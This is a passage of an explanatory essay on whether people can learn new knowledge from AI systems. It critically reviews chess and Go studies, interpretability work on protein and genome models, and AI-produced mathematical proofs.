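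So far, brain research has gained more hypotheses than findings from this work. Workspace theory originally predicted that particular neurons with long connections across the brain would carry conscious information. In Claude, the same neurons carry information inside and outside the J-space, and only the pattern of activity differs. Dehaene and Naccache now want to know whether the prefrontal cortex also uses overlapping patterns, which researchers could investigate by recording many neurons in people and animals.

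## Learning from a system that plays better than people

Board games are a good place to test whether people can learn what a machine has learned. Ratings measure how well a person or program plays, books and recorded games show what people already know, and chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. The argument for knowledge extraction also requires that the program win partly because it has learned something about the game that people don't know. Researchers must be able to find that knowledge inside the network and explain it in terms people understand, and people who learn it must then play better. Each of these conditions can fail even when the earlier ones hold.

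### Search and knowledge

People could learn little from a program that won only by calculating faster, because they cannot examine thousands of positions for every move. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) compares the network to a strong player's stock of concepts, such as the "bad bishop", and the search to the calculation the player does at the board.

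Some networks play chess at grandmaster level without search, so search alone does not explain how well chess systems play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies one such network, rated 2750. It plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled order, so some of what it learned seems to apply only to familiar kinds of position. Strong networks also still do some calculation when the search is switched off. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which traces a planning procedure inside a network that solves the puzzle game Sokoban, cites evidence that strong chess networks look a few moves ahead internally.

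Without its search, a chess network can also make elementary mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. By tracing and steering features, the researchers found that the network probably overestimated how much White's defence depended on a pawn on g2. Even a very shallow search finds a checkmate in one move, so this gap in what the network has learned doesn't show when the complete program plays.

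### A blind spot in Go

More search does not always help. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This worked even when KataGo searched up to 10 million steps per move. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

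KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) adapted the attacker with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. They also trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender, still won 81% of games when the defender searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Changing the network's architecture did not remove the weakness.

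Human players find the new rings no harder to deal with than the old ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn, and suspect this is because the programs trained mainly by playing against themselves. So a program can beat nearly everyone and still be wrong about something basic. A student who learned KataGo's way of judging whether a group is safe would also learn its mistake, so knowledge extracted from a program needs an independent check.

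### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes on its activations and could still predict many concepts that human players use. According to The Decoder, the researchers used about 100,000 human games and tested for concepts such as king safety and material advantage (having more valuable pieces than the opponent). Many of these concepts became readable around the stage of training when AlphaZero's opening play developed rapidly.

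This supports the claim that useful chess knowledge can be recovered from inside a network. But a probe can find only concepts that someone has already labelled, so it cannot discover new ones. Some of the information may also come straight from the board, as it did for probes on random networks. For example, anyone can calculate material advantage by counting the pieces.

Human concepts may be harder to find in the parts of a network closest to its decision. Lomasov and colleagues could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from early layers of their network, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy from deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the deeper layers may just discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

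Lin and colleagues started without labels. They trained sparse replacements, which work much like sparse autoencoders, for the parts of Leela's network. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one thing. One type of feature averaged 4.15 and single neurons averaged 2.05, so Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable may not extend to this network. To confirm what a feature meant, however, the researchers wrote a rule for it, such as "the opponent's queen threatens checkmate". This check works best for ideas that chess players can already put into words.

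### Finding concepts without labels

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. They assumed, as probes do, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. They found these directions by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with those it rejected, rather than by using labels.

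The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each position, they compared the chosen line with several rejected ones, some of which branched off only after a few moves. They looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected ones after every move, or lower if the plan was to prevent something. Many directions can meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero.

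A toy network with three activations shows how this works.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| After two moves | (1, 2, 4) | (2, 2, 1) | (−1, 0, 3) |

Suppose the chosen line has to score at least 1 higher each time. Without a margin, a direction of all zeros would qualify. The first number is higher in the chosen line after one move but lower after two, and the second is the same in both lines. Only the third is higher both times. The smallest direction that works is (0, 0, 0.5), which puts the chosen line ahead by 1 after one move and 1.5 after two.

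Such a direction might describe only one position, so the researchers tested whether another network could learn from it. They first collected more positions in which the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

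Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more than the other students when the researchers tested both groups on random positions. The selected positions therefore seem to have been better for learning chess in general, and only part of the gain was specific to the concept.

Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on grandmasters' games, and calculated the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions for AlphaZero's games than from those for the grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. Suppose a concept is (3, 0, 4). If the main directions for the grandmasters' games cover only the first two numbers, the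 best reconstruction is (3, 0, 0), with a squared error of 16. If those for AlphaZero's games cover the first and third, the error is zero, so the concept counts as novel. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The filter measures what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. If they understood a plan but thought it too risky, it would be rare in their games and could pass as novel. The researchers also found that, in one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and those from human games along 7,857. The board positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in human games, so the researchers take the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. Running both sets of games through a randomised copy of the network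 would show how much of the difference came from training.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles took part in the human test. Each received three or four concepts that no other player was given, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to find the best continuation in each puzzle, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and they asked the players to write down their thoughts at each stage. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the players worked at home, with two hours for the first stage, one for the second and two for the third. A correct move counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

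| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, but 7 of 15 is 9 percentage points more than 6 of 16.

### A bishop that goes too far and comes back

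In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where a black pawn can chase it away by advancing to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, giving the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black has had a free move with the pawn.

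A free move is usually an advantage, but this one exposes Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up White's queen for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White better, even though players usually count a queen as 9 points and the other two pieces together as 6. The exchange works because the black pawn is on h6, and White would be lost if the pawn had stayed where it was.

Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move to d2, which prepares to advance a pawn near White's own king. Giving up that pawn breaks the usual rules about material and king safety, but it opens the position when Black's pieces are badly placed to respond. Schut and colleagues say that both puzzles involve a quiet move that improves the pieces and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They admit it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common, or why they form a distinct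 concept.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. In the second puzzle, the player went beyond copying AlphaZero's move and explained its plan, pointing out that the queen move stops an enemy knight, protects a pawn and supports the later advance, which the player called "not natural". Still, explaining a plan in one position is easier than stating the idea that connects several positions, and even the researchers could give only a rough version of that idea. The players may have gained a skill without being able to put it into words, as often happens in chess.

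### Other explanations for the improvement

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. Scores changed by whole puzzles, and the standard error for eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles must be at least about 0.32. The true average could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, and the range could be wider. Luck alone is therefore not a very likely explanation, but it is harder to rule out than the paper suggests.

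The study also had no control group. The players might have improved just from spending three hours on AlphaZero's puzzles. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided them at random and each player saw so few. The first player had solved none at the start and so could not have done worse. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players might have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players already do. This is a serious possibility because the researchers deliberately looked for complex positions, so a player who learned only to distrust the obvious move could have improved on every concept.

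The grandmaster study lacked the comparison used with the student networks. Researchers could run a similar test with people by training one group on puzzles for a concept and another on equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games, then giving both groups the same new puzzles. If both improved equally, people would have learned from AlphaZero, but finding concepts in its activations would have added nothing. This is a realistic possibility because *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Go players took up new ideas just by studying AlphaGo's games.

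*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) counts machine teaching as successful only if people who study a machine's explanations do better on new cases than people who study only examples. Explanations written by language models did not meet this standard when the researchers used them to teach people a problem-solving strategy.

People who solve more puzzles may not win more games, because the right answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's choice, and AlphaZero can follow up a queen sacrifice with great accuracy. A person short of time might get better results with the bishop on e3. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero was trained to play optimally, whereas people can also exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time.

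### Explanations in words

Schut's team taught the concepts by example, so they did not have to describe them. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, started with descriptions instead and did not look inside the chess program. They had language models write short programs that check a position for a motif, such as a lead in material or a knight with few safe squares. They kept a motif if it was more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and did not largely duplicate another. To explain a move, they used motifs that tended to appear after that move but not after a weaker one.

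The researchers then tested whether the motifs still distinguished good positions from bad ones in continuations the method had not seen. Some of the bad positions were near misses, in which a player followed the good line but later threw away the advantage. They measured each motif's accuracy separately on the good positions, the ordinary bad ones and the near misses, and used the lowest of the three as its score. A motif with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 20% would score 20%. "Black has a pawn on d6" scored badly because it was also true of the near misses.

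Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average when the researchers simply asked it for motifs and 29.6% with their method, the best result among eight models. Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from both approaches and preferred the new method's in 59.9% of 232 choices, though the margin of error, from 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split. The study recorded only the players' preferences, so it does not show that either kind of explanation improves play.

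Most of the models' collections included a lead in material and having both bishops, which chess players have long valued. A few motifs were stranger, such as counting material only in the middle of the board. The method produces explanations that people can read and check, but many use ideas people already have. AlphaZero's concepts are more likely to be new, but nobody has stated them clearly.

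*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, suggests inventing new words for unfamiliar concepts. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model could then teach such a concept in conversation, answering the player's questions and choosing puzzles to suit what they already understood. The paper proposes testing understanding by asking the learner to predict where the concept applies. Grandmasters who could tell when to play AlphaZero's bishop move and when it would be a mistake would have learned more than to distrust natural moves in general.

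## Learning biology from models trained on biological data

The chess study's only standard for a right answer was AlphaZero's own choices, whereas in biology, laboratory experiments can provide an independent standard. If a model's internals suggest that a protein binds magnesium at a certain site, a biochemist can test whether it does.

Biology also suits knowledge extraction because people did not write most of the training data. Models of DNA or proteins learn from sequences that evolution produced, so they may pick up patterns that nobody has noticed, whereas a language model probably learned any medical fact it represents from something a person wrote. Such models can also predict very well. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that AlphaFold and the open-source Boltz give biologists accurate protein structures in minutes rather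 than months. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) describes the hope as "studying the model to study the biology".

A *discovery* has to be true and new to people. A *rediscovery*, which recovers something people already knew, is good evidence that a method works but teaches them no new biology. Judging a reported finding therefore means asking whether it was new, whether independent data or an experiment confirmed it, whether ordinary statistics could have found it, and whether the people reporting it sell the method.

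### Gaps in a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each kind of amino acid as a letter. A *protein language model* learns to fill in hidden letters in millions of these chains. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. It extracted 10,240 features from each of the model's six layers, which have 320 neurons each.

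To find out what the features represented, Simon and Zou compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records, for instance, which part of a protein binds to something. They scored each match with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of a feature's activations that fall on the concept, and recall (R) is the share of the concept that the feature covers. One feature activated on only two amino acids in a region found in certain enzymes, and never anywhere else. Its precision was 1, but its recall was only 0.011 because the region is hundreds of amino acids long, so its F1 would have been 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature activated anywhere in it, which raised this feature's recall and F1 to 1.

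With 0.5 as the threshold for a match, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. There were 32 times as many features as neurons, so the gap is smaller as a share of each, at 25% and 14%. But the features covered 143 concepts and the neurons only 15. The matches depended on what the model had learned, since no features matched any of the biological concepts when the researchers shuffled the model's weights, though hundreds still responded to a single kind of amino acid.

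Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature activated on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot labeled the Nudix box in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. The exception had a very similar sequence around the same point, and another database, InterPro, already listed a Nudix motif in it. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a larger region called peptidase S1. Since InterPro already had both entries, biologists evidently did not need to look inside a model to find them.

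Another feature suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar compound. Swiss-Prot marks the binding sites in one of these proteins, and the feature activated at similar places in others that were unmarked. These could be newly identified binding sites, but Simon and Zou say they still need validation. Both worked at Stanford University and released their code and an online browser for the features, so they had less commercial reason than a vendor to exaggerate.

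### Viral DNA in a genome model

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter in genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, much as a language model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company Goodfire describes working with Arc to train sparse autoencoders on one of the model's layers. The researchers then chose known biological structures and looked for features that were more active in sequences containing them.

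In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) report features that match several such structures. Some features marked the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it uses the gene, and introns, the parts it cuts out. Others responded to places where proteins attach to DNA to switch genes on or off. The best-known feature responded to *prophages*, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome.

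The prophage feature also activated on short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections, even after the researchers scrambled the letters of these pieces. They took this as a sign that Evo 2 had learned to associate the places where bacteria store this DNA with viruses, and had not just memorised viral sequences. It also means that the feature can respond to the surroundings of a sequence, so its activation alone does not prove that the DNA is viral.

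*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested how well the feature identifies prophages in 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is guessing, the feature scored 0.636 and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. geNomad, an existing tool that also searches for similarities to known viral genes, scored 0.794. The feature worked well in some genomes but gave a noisy signal in others. The researchers suggest that Evo 2 had too little training on some bacteria, or that it spreads the information across several features.

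They also tested the easier task of telling viral fragments from bacterial ones. On fragments of 2,000 DNA letters, a probe scored 0.951 on the trained Evo 2 and 0.618 on a version with random weights. Training had taught the model something about viruses, though much of the signal was already in the DNA sequence itself.

The same study found 305 candidate prophages missing from the published annotations. After checking the genes in each region by hand, the researchers judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Some of these may be real discoveries, but they came from pooling the predictions of many classifiers, not from interpreting a feature. Evo 2's laboratory experiments tested DNA that the model had generated, so they don't confirm its features either.

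### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The best candidate for a discovery comes from medicine. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company developing blood tests for brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on these fragments and other human DNA. The data included *methylation*, chemical marks that help control which genes a cell uses. The company then used blood from 81 people to train a classifier on Pleiades' activations to identify people with Alzheimer's disease.

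Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, investigates what the classifier relied on. Probes could read both a fragment's methylation and its length from the last layer, but this did not show which mattered for the diagnosis. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

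They then built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades. For each of 354 genome regions, they calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 resamples. Resampling cannot remove a coincidence present in the whole group, so the important test was on 25 people from a separate study. The table shows the results, with a plausible range for each true value.

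| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the group was too small to establish how much better it is than methylation. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 8 percentage points. Goodfire acknowledges that the length classifier might also have detected differences in how the studies collected their samples. The company said validation in larger groups was under way.

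Goodfire's contribution was to apply a known kind of marker, the length of DNA fragments in the blood, to Alzheimer's. Researchers already used fragment lengths to detect cancer, and *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* had compared them in stroke patients and healthy people in 2020. Earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on other properties of the DNA. For example, *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2024 review, discusses the total amount of DNA in the blood and the DNA that comes from neurons.

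Methylation and fragment length are also related. *DNA methylation analysis explores the molecular basis of plasma cell-free DNA fragmentation* reported in 2023 that low methylation makes DNA more accessible to the enzymes that cut it, which changes fragment lengths. Fragment length may therefore partly reflect methylation in a form that is easier to measure consistently.

The final classifier needs only fragment lengths, so ordinary statistics could have found the signal if someone had thought to look for it. Other researchers were already close to finding it. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) examined fragments from 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions, and found changes across a range of diseases without interpreting a model's internals. Interpretability added a reason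 to try fragment length before many other possibilities. This could save a lot of laboratory time, but measuring the saving would require giving another team the same blood data without the model.

Goodfire and Prima Mente both had an interest in a positive result. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer, and the trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is testing Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. GEN also gives Prima Mente's figure of 89% for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but that figure is for Pleiades and isn't evidence for the simpler classifier. When Goodfire tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

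### Why unknown features stay unlabelled

Most of these successes may be rediscoveries because researchers usually label features by comparing them with a list of known structures. If a feature matches one, they can name it and show that the name is right. A feature for something unknown matches nothing, so it looks the same as a feature with no biological meaning.

Most features are in this position. Swiss-Prot supplied labels for fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found across the layers of their model. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, trained an autoencoder with 40,960 features on a larger version of ESM-2. They added a training rule that encouraged features to activate on neighbouring amino acids together, because a *motif* is a short pattern of amino acids with a function. Of these features, 6,421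 activated on coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, but only 146 features closely matched known motifs in a database of about 350.

Not all of the unmatched features are new discoveries. About 400 each responded almost entirely to one kind of amino acid, and others may represent structures recorded in a different database. Testing them all would be expensive and would produce many false positives. For example, if 40 out of 800 unmatched features represented something real and unknown, a laboratory test that detected all 40 but gave false positives for 5% of the other 760 would produce 40 true findings and 38 false ones.

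Language models can describe features that match no database label, but they still depend on existing knowledge. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature, along with their Swiss-Prot information. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. One description was of the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural pattern that biologists had already named but Swiss-Prot did not label. An accurate description shows what activates the feature, but not whether the pattern does anything in a living cell.

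It is better to turn a proposed label into a prediction that could prove wrong, as *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* does. Researchers can also choose features by how they relate to laboratory measurements, which does not require anyone to have named the pattern. Using measurements of how mutations affected the stability of 412 protein regions, Hou and colleagues selected 1,404 features that helped predict stability in some of the regions, then tested them on regions with different sequences. The median correlation with the measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the original model on the full set. Such predictions are useful for designing proteins, but a list of 1,404 features does not explain what makes a protein stable.

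Experiments can also show that a model has learned less than the labels on its features suggest. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The models' features matched known groups of genes and interacting proteins, but contained little information about which genes control which others. Another Kendiukhov paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared the effects of switching off features with the results of experiments in which biologists had turned down individual genes. The direction of the effect matched 56.4% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Kendiukhov concludes that the models had mostly learned which genes tend to be active together. That is enough for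 many predictions, but a drug developer needs to know what will happen when a drug changes one of the genes.

Some newer candidates would be fairly easy to test. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, from 2026, studied nanobodies, small antibody fragments. Features associated with heat resistance pointed to amino acids biologists already knew to be important and to others whose role nobody had described. A laboratory could replace one of those others and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature. Replacing similar amino acids that the features did not pick out would show whether looking inside the model had helped choose the right ones.

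## Discovery without looking inside the model

Biologists look inside models of DNA and proteins partly because those models give no reasons for their predictions. People who argue for knowledge extraction assume that AI systems generally give no reasons, and that their outputs do not convey what they have learned. This fits a chess move made without explanation, but a language model can write an explanation. In late 2026, mathematicians learned new mathematics from AI by reading what it wrote.

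### A counterexample and an algorithm

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A linear *operator* is a rule that moves the points of a space, for instance by stretching or rotating it. A *subspace*, such as a line or plane through the origin, is *invariant* if the operator never moves its points out of it. If you stretch a rubber sheet sideways, points on the horizontal line through the centre stay on that line. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every operator has an invariant subspace besides the origin and the whole space. The problem was whether this is also true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, if the operator can stretch points only by a limited factor and the subspace must include its own boundary points.

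Claude built a counterexample, an operator with no invariant subspaces. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which joins larger and larger finite spaces and uses *nilpotent* operators, which turn everything into zero after enough repetitions. For example, an operator that shifts a list one place to the right turns (5, 3, 2) into (0, 5, 3), then (0, 0, 5), then (0, 0, 0). Small adjustments make the stages approach an operator on an infinite space. This limit has no invariant subspaces, even though every finite stage must have them. The argument takes five pages, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), and a mathematician can learn it from those pages without recording any of the model's activations.

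The second case is an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, showed how to find it in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either took very slightly longer or relied on random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified Astra's account of the algorithm, then simplified and clarified it. This is what Bau hopes interpretability will do for other machine knowledge, but the researchers started from text the model had written.

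### Why a checkable proof needs no history

Suppose someone conjectures that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, as it is for n from 0 to 39. A program outputs 44 as a counterexample. Since 44² + 44 + 41 = 2021 = 43 × 47, the conjecture is false. The arithmetic is enough to confirm this, so it doesn't matter whether the program reasoned, searched or guessed.

Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July 2026, can also be checked without looking inside the model. The conjecture said that if a rule moves points using polynomials, and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial rule can always move the points back. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that a counterexample could be a rule with such a determinant that still moves two different points to the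 same place. Anyone with the formula can calculate the determinant and try the two points.

Longer proofs need more checking, and mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one program to check another's work is not circular here, because the kernel follows fixed logical rules, unlike a language model. It adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and these versions are unlikely to share a bug.

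People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Mathematicians already had counterexamples to the invariant subspace problem in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, so a proof about the wrong kind of space would have added little. In an audit of the counterexample, Go Check Yourself (2026) confirmed that Claude's formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and that the proof passes three separate kernels. The auditors did not have to trust Claude or know how it found the construction.

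### What a correct proof can leave unexplained

Both 40 and 44 are counterexamples to the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime, but only 40 helps explain why it fails. Since 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, adding 41 gives 41 × 41. The same argument works whatever number replaces 41, so no formula of this kind can always give primes.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thinks the Jacobian counterexample is like the first kind. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports his view that it "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are many polynomials and machines can search them better than people. Mathematicians can probably learn more from the invariant subspace paper, because they may be able to reuse its method of construction.

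The extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026 and released about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof ran to about 60,000 pages when written out in ordinary language. Bau had the same problem with his fractal program, on a far smaller scale. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or new connections.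 Mathematicians will get that benefit only once they can follow the proof.

Rewriting the proof may be enough to make it understandable. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is still too long for a person to absorb easily, but the reduction suggests that much of the difficulty came from how the proof was written. A record of Claude's activations would have been much longer than the original proof.

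People have found ideas in readable arguments produced by AI. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, gives an example in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026). The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with an arrangement of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model later ruled out five by proving that any colouring with five colours would imply a better-behaved one, in which areas make sense in a weak way, and then that no such colouring exists. Gasarch had assumed that the model had found a larger arrangement of points. Researchers had studied well-behaved colourings before, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new.

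Sometimes other people have to explain a model's result. A start-up used Claude Fable 5.2 to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Four Stanford researchers then expanded and explained the proof. 72news.ru (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that the computer scientist Shachar Lovett thinks the proof contains techniques that mathematicians can adopt.

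Readers can even find results that the company did not announce. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir were reading a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication when they noticed a proof about a different problem, checking a list for duplicates. It showed that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to do this grows faster than the length of the list. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems had grown only in proportion to the input. The Lean code does not cover the proof about duplicates, so specialists have to check it by reading.

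### What Go players learned from moves

People can also learn from outputs that come without written reasons. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move played and after the move the program preferred. A smaller gap between the two estimates meant a better decision. They also recorded when each game first differed from every earlier game in their collection.

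Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

Comparing periods cannot prove that the programs caused all of this, because other things about professional Go may have changed too. The measure also favours moves that a program rates highly, so players could have improved their scores partly by memorising its openings. But the study covers real games over many years, whereas the AlphaZero experiment involved four grandmasters and had no control group.

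### When opacity matters in science

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks much of the same reasoning applies in sciences without proofs. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), he distinguishes how scientists arrive at an idea from how they justify it. If a network only suggests a hypothesis, and scientists then test it by methods they understand, the justification does not depend on the network, so the network's opacity does little harm.

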